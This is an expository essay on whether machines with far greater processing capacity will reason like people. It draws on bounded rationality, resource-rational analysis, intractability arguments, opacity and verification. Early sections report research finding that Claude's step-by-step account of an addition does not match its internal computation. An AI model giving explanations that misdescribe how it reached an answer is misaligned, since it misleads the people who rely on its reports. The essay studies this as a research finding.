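# Whether human-like reasoning can be expected of machines with far greater processing capacity

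## What the question asks and the terms it needs

People expect human-like reasoning from artificial intelligence in two senses. Some predict that a machine that becomes good enough at thinking will think roughly as people do. Others demand that a machine that helps to settle a loan application, a diagnosis or a mathematical proof give reasons that a person can follow. The question matters to psychologists, computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers, and a fair part of their disagreement arises because "human-like reasoning" covers several different things.

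A small sum is enough to separate them. Ask a person for 36 + 59 and the answer is 95. Ask how they got it, and many will say that they added the 6 and the 9, wrote down the 5 and carried the one. Claude, a family of AI models made by the company Anthropic, gives the same answer and, on request, the same account. Yet Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes something else going on inside one of these models, where one path estimates the rough size of the total while another works out its last digit. (The person's account may be no better. An adult who has done such sums for decades could easily have rounded 59 up to 60, taken one off, and then recited the school method out of habit.)

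Whether the machine's reasoning counts as human-like here depends on which of three things the phrase means:

1. *Same answers*: the system gets right what people get right, and goes wrong where people go wrong.
2. *Same steps*: it reaches its answers by the route that people take.
3. *Followable reasons*: it gives reasons in a form that people can follow, whatever the route was.

When Claude adds 36 and 59, it gives the same answer as people do and reasons they can follow, but it does not take the steps it describes. Agreement on one correct sum is weak evidence that a machine resembles people, since a pocket calculator also gives 95. Shared errors are stronger evidence: somebody who forgets to carry will write 85, and a machine that made this mistake on only the sums where people make it would resemble them in a way that the calculator doesn't. Forgetting to carry now and then is a slip,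 but somebody who does it regularly, so that their totals keep coming out too low, has a bias, which is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated norm such as logic, probability theory or, here, arithmetic. The norm has to be stated because a judgement can depart from one norm and satisfy another. People who ask for human-like AI rarely want the biases, so what they want can differ from what they should expect, even within the *same answers* sense.

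### Language models and their written reasoning

Most of the systems in dispute are language models. *Mathematics of LLMs 2026* (2026), an introduction for linguists, statisticians and mathematicians, defines a large language model as a system that takes some text and assigns probabilities to the word that might come next. To produce an answer, a program repeatedly runs the model, picks a word according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions are good. Nobody writes its strategies by hand. Anthropic says that models perform billions of computations for each word they write, and acknowledges that its developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

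A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps are called its chain of thought. The model predicts each new line from the text so far, including the lines it has just written, so it can use the chain of thought much as a person uses scratch paper, and a longer chain often leads to a better answer. The name can mislead, because the model generates this text word by word, like all its output, and the text is not a log of the billions of computations underneath. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the answer, and researchers have to find out whether a given chain of thought is faithful. There is even less reason to treat "I carried the one" as a record, since the model writes it afterwards, when asked about an answer it has already given.

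Anthropic suggests that the model's account of its arithmetic differs from its actual computation because it learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to *do* arithmetic internally without any such guide, and so develops its own methods.

### Three claims that pull against one another

The same split appears on a larger scale once machines do better than the people who want to understand them. Three claims, each plausible taken alone, are in tension:

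- Machines surpass people at some tasks partly because they lack human limits.
- The form of human reasoning partly reflects those limits.
- People want machines to give their reasons in human form.

Griffiths, who works on both psychology and computer science at Princeton, sets out the limits in question in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020). He names limits on time, computation and communication (no brain can copy its contents into another), and traces familiar features of human thought to them, such as breaking a problem into parts, teaching and language. Machines need not work under any of these limits, so he concludes that they may well lack those features. His claim that machines escape human limits is consistent with his claim that those limits shape human thought.

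The claim that limits shape human reasoning also fits the wish for reasons in human form. Listeners have the same limits as speakers, so a person can take in about a few short steps in words. Even machine superiority is compatible with that wish if people want only reasons they can follow, because a system can compute in one way and report in another, as the sum showed.

A problem arises when all three are present and people who wanted reasons they could follow begin, without saying so, to want those reasons to be the machine's actual steps as well. If part of the machine's advantage comes from computation that has no human form, then an account in human form leaves out some of what made the answer good. Restricting the machine to reasoning that a person could have done would avoid this, but it would give up part of the advantage.

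This is not a logical contradiction, since a wish can't contradict a fact. The word "partly" also matters, because some of the form of human reasoning may come from logic or from the structure of the problems, and would then bind any reasoner. In tasks where much of the form comes from these sources, an account people can follow might lose very little. How much it loses is an empirical matter and probably varies a good deal from task to task.

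Griffiths's argument also may not imply that machines will reason in an alien way. He reasons from the problem that a system has to solve, and a large part of a language model's problem is to predict text written by people, with all their human limits. Training therefore pulls the model's writing towards human form, but not necessarily its hidden computation, which fits Anthropic's account of the addition case. So a human-sounding explanation is poor evidence that the model took human-like steps.

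### What greater processing capacity consists of

Processing capacity here means how much a system can compute, hold in memory, read and search in a given time. A single number for it would be misleading, because how far machines are ahead, and why, varies across these abilities.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate human speed, measured as information throughput, at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in roughly a billion. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) uses typing to show what the lower figure measures. The typist's choice of key counts as information because it changes the text, but how hard she presses it doesn't count. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that the figure is contested. It gives higher rates for particular activities, about 39 bits per second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading, though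 these are still far below the sensory rate.

The human brain appears to have ample raw computation. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) cites an estimate of 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> logical operations per second. At a speaking rate of 150 words a minute, the low end is about 400 billion operations per spoken word, more than the "billions of computations" that Anthropic mentions for each word Claude writes. The comparison is rough at best, because the units don't match and the brain estimate dates from 1989. Still, it suggests that the human bottleneck is deliberate thought and speech, which proceed one step at a time.

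The machine's speed is clearest in how fast it processes text. GPT-3, a language model released by OpenAI in 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Griffiths estimates that a person would need more than 5,000 years to speak that many words without a break. *Less is More* (2025) notes that training a large language model can take weeks, and attributes the fast processing to heavy use of parallel hardware.

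The human counterpart to a model's training data is a lifetime of reading. Somebody who reads two books a week from the age of 8 to the age of 78 gets through 7,280 books, according to *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers*. At 100,000 words a book, that is about 730 million words, less than a five-hundredth of what GPT-3, an old model, learned from. People also learn by looking and doing, but Griffiths points out that a whole life supplies less than a million hours of experience of any kind. People can learn from so little because they have what machine-learning researchers call inductive biases, which are whatever, other than the data, steers a learner towards one conclusion over another. These biases are not errors, and a child without any could not learn to recognise a tiger from a handful of examples.

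Working memory is the information a reasoner can hold in mind at once. *Artificial Stupidity* cites the psychologist George Miller's classic figure of seven items, plus or minus two. An item can be a large chunk of information, and experts pack more into each one than beginners do. A language model can draw on all the text in front of it, up to a fixed limit, for each word it produces. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that handle images as well as text. It gave some of them up to 500 video frames for a single question, and the models used on average about 4,000 tokens of reasoning per question before answering.

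The last part is parallel search. People usually pursue one line of thought at a time, whereas a machine can spread a search over many processors and pool the results. Griffiths's example is the Rubik's cube. Heavy computation has shown that no position is more than 20 moves from the solution, while the fastest human solvers take around 50. But the human methods fit in a short booklet, while the 20-move solutions are stored in a very large lookup table.

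### Where machines are ahead in late 2026, and where they are not

With capacity of this kind, machines now do better than most or all people at some tasks that require a great deal of reasoning. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper from November, mentions a gold-medal performance at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university students, and AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which found that models match or beat human experts on doctoral-level science questions and in mathematics competitions. The same survey found that a leading model reads analog clocks correctly only about half the time.

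The clock is one of many such cases. Guo and colleagues wrote 522 questions about images and short videos that any attentive adult should be able to answer, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why a man stops running after a bus. Twenty people got 93.1% right. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6% at its highest reasoning effort. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause. In 53%, the model had misread something visible in the picture, and in 41% it had missed something implied but not shown. Faulty logic accounted for only 5%.

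So the models fall short mostly in what Guo and colleagues call intuitive inference, rather than in step-by-step reasoning. They define intuitive inference as fast, automatic, and available even to someone who would find it hard to explain their answer. People scored 85.7% even on the questions they felt unsure about. This is a problem for anyone who equates human reasoning with reasoning that people can follow, because people beat the models by a wide margin on judgements they may not be able to explain. The models often got the answer wrong even after writing thousands of tokens of reasoning.

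Kelly and colleagues found a different weakness when they gave models 544 elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to get a task right on every repeat and every close variant. Errors in visual perception again caused most of the wrong answers (73%).

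Both tests use questions selected for the gap they measure. Guo and colleagues kept 522 of 3,466 draft questions, using only those on which human reviewers agreed unanimously. Kelly and colleagues built theirs from prompts that at least one of five models had failed at least once. The results show that such gaps exist, but not how often an ordinary user would run into them. The gaps also may not last, since Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test within six months.

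### Explaining, justifying and verifying

"Give your reasons" can be a request to explain, justify or verify an answer, and the sum 36 + 59 illustrates the difference. To *explain* an answer is to say what produced it, and "I carried the one" is a false explanation of how Claude got 95. To *justify* an answer is to give grounds for thinking it right. Carrying the one is a good justification of 95, even if nobody has ever used it to get there. To *verify* an answer is to establish that it is correct, for instance by subtracting 59 from 95 and getting 36, which doesn't require knowing how anyone arrived at the answer.

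The difference matters little in arithmetic but a lot in a loan decision. Suppose a bank turns an applicant down and tells her that her income is too low for the repayments. That may be a sound justification, but if she suspects that her postcode decided the matter, she is asking for an explanation, and no justification will answer her question. A justification only needs reasons she can follow, while an explanation must also accurately describe the steps that led to the decision. Verification may be impossible, because nobody can observe whether she would have repaid a loan she never received.

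In mathematics the reverse can happen. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. A mathematician who learns that Lean has accepted a machine's proof has excellent grounds for believing the theorem, but may still have no idea why it is true.

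## How limits on time, computation and communication shape reasoning

Human limits may shape which methods people use to reason, as well as how well they reason. On this view, someone with little time and memory does best by using different methods from someone with plenty, and people do use many of the methods that suit limited time and memory. If so, extra capacity changes which methods are worth using, and whether machines will reason as people do depends partly on how much of their time and computing capacity thinking takes up.

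### Bounded rationality

In economics, the standard starting point for this idea is Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Simon objected to classical economic theory's assumption that a decision-maker attaches a payoff to every possible outcome, ranks all the payoffs consistently, and knows how likely each outcome is. He saw no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed treating limited computing power as one of the conditions of the problem, like an animal's top running speed. This approach became known as bounded rationality.

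His example is a person selling a house. She decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it, without working out the best price she could get. A threshold like this is sensible if offers arrive one at a time and she has to accept or refuse each before she sees the next, even though it seems odd to be equally content with $16,000 and $25,000. Psychologists call this rule *satisficing*.

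Simon also tried a shortcut in chess. He estimated that eight moves by each side from a middle-game position allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal sequences. A player can examine far fewer by looking for clearly won positions and then checking whether the opponent can avoid them. In the two positions Simon tried, this method left fewer than 100 sequences to consider. Two positions are a tiny sample, but the reduction would still be very large if the estimate were off by a factor of a thousand.

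Simon thought people's shortcuts might not be the best ones available, even to a reasoner with exactly human limits. Bounded rationality therefore rules out some strategies as too demanding but leaves open which of the rest a sensible reasoner would choose. In the talk *Humans*, Griffiths (2019) says Simon wrote in a letter to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer that he had left this vague on purpose.

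### Counting the cost of thinking

Computer scientists were the first to fill the gap, and they did it for machines. They call a program *bounded-optimal* if it does at least as well as any other program that the same hardware could run. The standard is attainable by definition, whereas the classical one usually isn't. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply it to people. A resource-rational strategy makes the best use of limited computation, with the cost of thinking counted, and they define it by a formula that reads, slightly simplified:

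*h*\* = the strategy *h* in *H* that maximises E[*u*(result)] − E[cost(*t*, *ρ*, *λ*)]

*H* is the set of strategies that the brain in question can carry out, and E is an expected value, the average over what might happen. The first term is how good the resulting decision is likely to be, measured as utility *u*. The second is the expected cost of reaching it, which depends on the time *t* that the strategy takes, the mental resources *ρ* that it ties up, and the value *λ* of whatever else the person could have done with them. Classical theory has only the first term and applies it to actions. It doesn't describe how anyone arrives at an action, because it assumes that doing so uses no time or mental resources.

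Under the formula, satisficing is a reasonable policy when information takes a lot of effort to gather. Lieder and Griffiths describe someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75 whatever happens, so she takes it without looking at the other five. She may give up a few dollars, but she avoids reading five more descriptions.

Finding the best strategy would itself take thought, which seems to start a regress. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people almost never calculate the best strategy. They think people instead use simple rules that fit the situations they usually meet, and that these rules come mostly from evolution, childhood development and practice. These processes are limited too, so the rules will only approximate the best strategy.

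A strategy can be optimal by this standard and still be biased. In his talk, Griffiths uses the example of Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers. Someone deciding whether to play, who imagined each outcome as often as it would really occur, would have to imagine 38 outcomes to have a 99.9% chance of picturing the bullet even once. (Griffiths gives a figure of about 51, which by this calculation is the number for 99.99%.) Few people would want to think for that long before deciding. With only a few samples, it is better to imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how much is at stake, so that the bullet comes to mind early. As a result, extreme events will seem more likely than they are. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* gives the same kind of explanation for why people overrate vivid dangers.

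This bias helps only when samples are scarce. A machine that could imagine 10,000 outcomes in the same time would do better without the bias, because it would imagine the bullet often enough anyway.

A theorist who may choose the costs freely can probably make almost any behaviour look optimal, and the method that Lieder and Griffiths recommend tells researchers to revise their assumptions about limits when predictions fail. They require the costs to be realistic and the predictions to be tested on new data. These requirements help, but how much depends on who revises the assumptions. Still, the theory's predictions can fail in particular cases. Lieder and Griffiths cite studies of quick visual judgements, such as whether more dots are drifting left or right, in which people gather more evidence than the optimal policy would, and so think for too long. They say it is too early to know how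 resource-rational people are.

### How many times to imagine the traffic

*One and Done* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) works through the trade-off for a single decision. It starts from a puzzle about how people guess. When people are told that a cake has been in the oven for 45 minutes and are asked to guess its total baking time, the middle guess is close to what an ideal statistician would give, but the individual guesses are scattered in much the same pattern as the baking times of real cakes. Each person seems to think of one or two plausible cakes and report their baking time. This seems a very poor method, because statisticians who estimate a distribution by sampling from it would normally take hundreds or thousands of samples.

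Whether it is poor depends on how much time or computation a sample takes. One example is a driver who must choose between a bridge and a tunnel. Suppose that, given everything she knows, the bridge has a 0.7 chance of being faster today. She can't access this number directly, but she can imagine how the traffic might be, and each scenario she imagines favours the bridge with probability 0.7. She imagines *k* scenarios and takes the route that most of them favour.

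Write *p* for 0.7 and *q* for the probability that the majority favours the bridge. She is right if she picks the bridge and it is faster, or picks the tunnel and *that* is faster, so her chance of being right is

*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*).

With one scenario, *q* is 0.7, and her chance of choosing the faster route is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. With three, the bridge wins the majority if it is faster in all three (probability 0.343) or in exactly two (0.441), so *q* is 0.784 and her chance rises to 0.614. However long she thinks, her chance can't exceed 0.70, because the tunnel is faster on three days in ten.

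Now let a right choice be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and charge her a fixed price for each scenario.

| Scenarios imagined | Majority favours the bridge (*q*) | Chance of being right | Net value at 0.02 each | Net value at 0.0001 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.580 | 0.560 | 0.580 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.614 | 0.554 | 0.613 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 0.699 | −0.201 | 0.695 |
| 101 | 1.000 | 0.700 | −1.320 | 0.690 |

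If each scenario carries a penalty of 0.02, one scenario is slightly better than three, and 45 would be far too many. If the penalty is 0.0001, even 101 scenarios are better than either one or three, but 45 is best, because beyond that the gain in accuracy is smaller than the added penalty.

So the same rule, applied to the same problem, leads to different behaviour depending on how much time or computation thinking takes. The driver who imagines one scenario takes the tunnel on 30% of such days, and an observer might call her inconsistent. A machine that runs 45 scenarios takes it about once in 400. Neither is making a mistake, given the time or computation each needs to think. Someone who had studied only the driver would be wrong to predict that a more capable reasoner would decide as she does, or that it would think without end.

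Deducting a fixed amount for each sample is a simplification. Vul and colleagues instead count the time each sample takes, which the reasoner could use for further decisions. If acting takes a second, someone with 100 seconds can make 100 random guesses and, at a dollar for each right answer, will earn about $50. If she first takes a sample by imagining one scenario, and that also takes a second, she has time for only 50 decisions and can earn no more than $50 even if she gets them all right. When samples are quicker, taking some earns more than guessing. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer earns, one sample per decision is the best policy as long as a sample takes more than about a tenth as long as the action. Vul and colleagues find much the same for choices among up to 32 options, and for policies that stop sampling early once the evidence clearly favors one option.

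They also looked for signs that people adjust in this way. From 25 published experiments in which people repeatedly bet on one of two outcomes, they estimated how many samples people seemed to be using and compared this with how much money careful choice would have gained. The correlation was 0.61. That fits the theory, but the number of samples is inferred from people's choices, and the experiments differed in many other ways. Higher stakes might just make people pay more attention, without anything like sampling.

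### What the three limits produce

Most of these calculations concern a single decision, but Griffiths gives a separate argument for how each of his three limits shapes human intelligence as a whole.

Because their time is limited, people have to learn from little data. They must learn some things in time to survive, as with the child and the tiger, and the rest within a lifetime. Limited time also affects the choice between exploring (trying things in order to learn) and exploiting (using what one already knows). Knowledge is worth more when there are more chances left to use it, so people should explore when young and rely more on what they know later. Griffiths suggests that this early exploration may be part of what childhood is for.

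Learning quickly requires good inductive biases. Griffiths proposes viewing evolution as a first round of training that supplies them. A machine-learning technique called metalearning works in a similar way. In an inner loop, a system learns many small tasks from a few examples each. An outer loop then adjusts the system's starting point so that it learns the next batch better. The inner loop corresponds to a life and the outer loop to the history of a species. People who build machines are under less pressure to develop good inductive biases, because they can often collect more data instead.

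Griffiths argues that people break problems into parts because their computation is limited. Somebody solving a Rubik's cube completes one side first and then treats the rest as a smaller problem. The stored 20-move solutions have no such stage. Early AI researchers made subgoals central to their programs because they saw people using them, but Griffiths does not consider subgoals a necessary part of intelligence. A system with enough computation could plan straight through to the end. Its individual moves might then make little sense to an observer, since the only purpose of each would be a slightly better chance of winning much later.

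The third limit is on communication. If people could copy what they have learned into one another's heads, Griffiths points out, being eaten by a tiger might not be such a bad outcome, since somebody else would keep the experience. As it is, people have to teach, talk and write, and to set up institutions such as companies and scientific journals that outlast their members. He describes how knowledge could accumulate this way even if each person believes only one thing at a time. The rule for a single ideal learner is Bayes' rule, which can be applied one observation at a time:

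*p*(*h* | *d*<sub>1</sub>, …, *d*<sub>*n*</sub>) ∝ *p*(*d*<sub>*n*</sub> | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d*<sub>1</sub>, …, *d*<sub>*n*−1</sub>)

The probability of a hypothesis after a new observation is proportional to its previous probability multiplied by how well it predicted that observation. A population can share the work of this calculation. Each person holds one hypothesis, and the share of people holding it represents its probability. After each observation, members of the next generation choose whom to learn from, favouring people whose hypothesis predicted it well. The mix of beliefs in the new generation then approximates the conclusion of an ideal Bayesian learner, although nobody in it has seen all the data or done the full calculation. This works only if people copy those who predicted well. If they copy the rich or the confident, the population may accumulate beliefs that the evidence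 doesn't support.

Griffiths concludes that machines may lack these features of human reasoning, but he allows for exceptions. A space probe with little power, a slow link to Earth and no second chance would face much the same problems as a person and might come to reason like one. A program that has to adapt to a new user before she loses patience might do so too.

Griffiths acknowledges that all vertebrates share these limits. Mice have short lives and small brains and can't copy their memories, but they don't keep written records. The limits may explain why teaching and subgoals are useful, but something else must explain why people use them so much. This somewhat weakens the inference about machines, because removing a limit removes only one reason for a trait, and a machine may show it for others.

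### Reasons to expect some similarity

One of those other reasons is that machines have limits too. In his talk, Griffiths says that no realistic organism can meet the classical standard of rationality, and he includes computers. In many problems, greater capacity helps surprisingly little. Simon's figure of 10<sup>24</sup> sequences over sixteen half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player) works out at about 32 legal moves per position. Looking one half-move further therefore multiplies the work by 32, and looking four further multiplies it by about a million. A computer a million times faster than its predecessor could search only about four half-moves deeper by brute force. A machine that checked a thousand billion sequences per second would still need more than 30,000 years for Simon's sixteen half-moves.

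So shortcuts remain useful, and a good enough one can make up for a very large disadvantage in processing speed. Griffiths estimates that when Garry Kasparov played IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in the 1990s, he could evaluate perhaps three moves a second and the machine about 100,000, which is if anything a low figure for Deep Blue. That 33,000-to-one advantage lets an exhaustive search look about three half-moves further ahead. Kasparov lost most of the decisive games in their 1997 match, but he could compete at all because he barely considered most of the moves that the machine examined.

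How far this argument reaches depends on how fast a problem grows. In chess, each extra step ahead multiplies the work. By contrast, a machine with a million times more computing power can add up a column of figures a million times longer without shortcuts. The Rubik's cube has a fixed number of positions, and computers were eventually able to deal with all of them, though the problem had at first looked like chess. A machine that does have to economise needn't do it the way humans do, as the driver and the machine with 45 scenarios showed. The limits that remain are a reason to expect shortcuts of some kind, but much less reason to expect the ones that fit a human working memory.

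Training on human text is a more specific reason to expect human-like reasoning. If Griffiths is right about communication, people's writing records the results of working under their limits, including ways of dividing up problems, concepts they found worth naming, and proofs cut into steps a reader can follow. A language model can learn to use subgoals from this writing even if it doesn't share the limits that made people need them. This influence may weaken if developers later train the model by rewarding correct answers regardless of method, since that training doesn't favor human methods over better ones.

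A third argument starts from the fact that all reasoners face the same world. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that as neural networks improve, even those trained on different data for different purposes come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways. The natural abstraction hypothesis, from AI alignment research, is the broader idea that some ways of summarising the world are so useful for prediction that almost any capable learner will find them. "Tree" and "temperature" are plausible candidates. On either view, a machine and a person would share many concepts, even if they had very different limits, because those concepts fit the world.

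Agreement between networks would be weak support for the broader claim, because today's networks have similar designs and often learn from overlapping data. Systems can also share concepts without reasoning in the same steps. A grandmaster and a chess program both need to represent check and checkmate, but they may choose moves in very different ways. If the hypotheses are true, their main implication is that machines could more easily give reasons people can follow, since a machine whose concepts match human ones has less to translate.

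### Whether learning can get there at all

All three arguments for similarity assume that machine learning can get close to human behaviour. Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues deny this. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024) they claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, and conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are at best "decoys". A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could solve more than small cases. If they are right, greater processing capacity will not help much, for the same reason that it doesn't help much with exhaustive search in chess.

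They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person did in it, and her task is to find a program, no longer than some length *K*, that behaves as a person might. The standard she has to meet is very low:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*<sub>*s*</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

*A* is her program and *s* is a new situation. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*<sub>*s*</sub> is the set of behaviours appropriate in *s*. The fraction is the chance of picking an appropriate behaviour at random. Her program only has to do better than this chance by a margin *ε*(*n*), which may shrink as the problem size *n* grows, but not too fast. She also doesn't have to succeed every time. If even this is intractable, building something that passes for a person surely is too.

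The proof shows that an efficient method for Ingenia's problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard. The input to Perfect-vs-Chance is a set of bit strings, each labelled yes or no, with a guarantee that either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to determine which is true. If Ingenia had an efficient method for her own problem, one could run it on the labelled strings. It would return a program that beats chance in the first case but couldn't in the second, so the result would show which case holds. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no such method can exist.

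Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the same proof would also rule out tasks machines can already do. Neural networks have learned to classify images well in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Yet one can replace human cognition with "image recognition in ImageNet" throughout the argument, without changing the mathematics, and conclude that this task is intractable. One could even "prove" that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

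He traces the error to the examples, which are human behaviour in the informal argument but can come from any source in the proof, so long as a computer can generate them efficiently. Human behaviour is highly structured. A person playing chess makes legal moves, for example, and photographs of the world aren't random dots. The general class also includes sources built to defeat any learner, such as labels scrambled by a cryptographic function. A method could learn well from people but fail on those sources, and then it couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. If Ingenia's method does have to work for every such source, the result is correct, but it shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

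Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be defended by finding hard-to-learn patterns within human behaviour. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, perhaps including ones whose results no learner could predict. But the learning problem may become much easier if the examples include the steps people write down, and may stop being interesting if they don't. For instance, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, but this tells us little about whether machines can learn to think like people.

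Inductive biases are the other obstacle he sees. No method is best for every pattern, but some methods may work very well for a particular kind, as networks designed for images do with photographs. The website Neerlandistiek (2024), in a report on a talk by van Rooij, states the theorem with a related qualification: learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". (NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.) Practical machine learning depends on such assumptions.

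Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. He acknowledges that the conclusion may still be true, since nobody has shown that human behaviour is efficiently learnable, and a better proof might start from a mathematical description of what makes behaviour human, which nobody has. Children offer some evidence that it can be learned efficiently, because they come to behave like people after a few years of experience. But a child starts with what evolution provided, and learns by acting in the world and getting replies, with a body much like those of the people it learns from. Ingenia has only her examples, and would have to find an equally good starting point with less computation than evolution used.

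## Whether a limited reasoner can follow or check a stronger one

People who rely on a machine that doesn't reason as they do can try to follow how it reached an answer or check that the answer is right. Philosophers have given reasons to doubt that people will be able to follow the machine's reasoning, but computer scientists have proved that a weak checker can sometimes establish claims it could never have worked out alone.

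### Processes that nobody can survey

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Paul Humphreys, 2008) gives the usual definition of epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements (roughly, everything in it that bears on whether the result is justified). It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes knowing them all impossible. A company's accounts are opaque to a new employee only until she has studied them, but a simulation that runs through billions of steps stays opaque because no person or group could in practice examine and justify each one. Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are like this, and he uses the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the question of how people can evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

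Knowing *all* of the relevant elements is a demanding standard, and what counts as relevant varies from person to person. One mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to bother with. Opacity also depends on the methods available. Humphreys accepts that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that computers now solve by brute calculation, the opacity would disappear. Nobody would need the long calculation any more, though it would still be just as hard to survey.

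Others have adjusted the definition. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers it too narrow, though he agrees that simulations involve too many computations. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds a time limit, calling a process opaque if the person responsible for a decision can't survey its steps in time. This seems right for practical purposes, since a doctor who has to choose a treatment today can't use an analysis that will take ten years.

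Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) examines why machine learning in particular produces opacity, in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. Burrell argues that opacity would remain even if companies kept no methods secret and everyone could read code. Training optimises a very large number of quantities together, and the result doesn't fit human-scale reasoning. For example, a spam filter might add up small weights for 10,000 words. Anybody could look up the weight for "invoice", but the filter may have blocked a message because of a few hundred weights, none of which mattered much by itself.

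Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, asks to whom a system is opaque. He calls opacity *shallow* when a bank could find out why its system refused a customer but doesn't tell her. It is *standard*, the familiar "black box", when the bank's own experts can't explain the refusal, and *deep* when experts could not possibly remove it. His case for deep opacity concerns data. Nobody can guarantee that an anonymous medical dataset will stay anonymous, because nobody knows what future methods will extract from it or what other data it will be combined with. This doesn't show that a language model's reasoning is impossible to understand. A model's developers have every number inside it, but they lack a way to turn those numbers into something a person can understand.

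### Calculus for cats

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, argues in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022) that people should give up hoping that more capable machines will be able to explain things to them, just as nobody expects to teach calculus to a cat. He compares the human brain, with about 100 trillion synapses, to a cat's, with about 10 trillion, and to PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Such models were growing roughly tenfold a year, so he expected them to pass humans by the end of the decade.

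The synapse count is the weakest part of this argument, and Schwartz himself calls the estimate crude. A parameter isn't equivalent to a synapse, and the count doesn't explain why a cat can't learn calculus.

Schwartz has a better argument from particle physics. Physicists identify an unstable particle called the top quark by what it decays into, and traditionally they search for signs of an intermediate particle, the W boson. A neural network trained on simulated decays, with no theory built in, does significantly better. Physicists can extract a few simple measurements from the network, but Schwartz says the network always outperforms those measurements and that its power lies in this margin, which he expects to grow. He also suspects that people prize symmetry in physics partly because it breaks the subject into manageable blocks, and that machines may use more powerful concepts that no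 human will ever grasp.

Mario Krenn and colleagues argued the opposite in the same journal, saying that a machine that understands something should be able to pass that understanding on to a person. Schwartz compares this to a saying often attributed to Ernest Rutherford, that you don't understand a scientific concept unless you can explain it to a child. He replies that a child and a Nobel laureate have the same cognitive capacity on an evolutionary timescale, so a laureate's success in explaining a concept to a child is little evidence that a far more capable machine could explain one to a person.

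But people, unlike cats, have language, so they can ask what a term means and say where they got lost. They also have writing, so they don't have to hold everything in working memory, and they have tools, including computers. Schwartz calls good notation invaluable in physics and gives Feynman diagrams as an example. This counts somewhat against his argument, because it shows that people can extend what they understand without any change in their brains. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any single step of any computation, while a cat can't carry out even one step of a calculus proof.

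The trouble is the number of steps. Working through a billion of them at one per second, without sleeping, would take a person almost 32 years, and she might still not understand why the answer came out as it did. Language and writing therefore give us reason to reject the claim that machines could explain nothing to us, but some of what makes a machine's answer good may have no short description. Schwartz's quark example supports this possibility, but it doesn't show that the extra accuracy comes from deep concepts that humans lack, because thousands of small, uninteresting corrections could produce the same gain.

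### Checking what one could not have found

People, unlike cats, can also check answers they would not have found. Suppose someone claims that 8,051 is not prime. Someone looking for its factors by trial would divide by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and succeed with the 23rd prime. Someone given the factors 83 and 97 can check the claim with one multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long, the multiplication is still easy for a computer, but no known method for ordinary computers finds the factors in a reasonable time.

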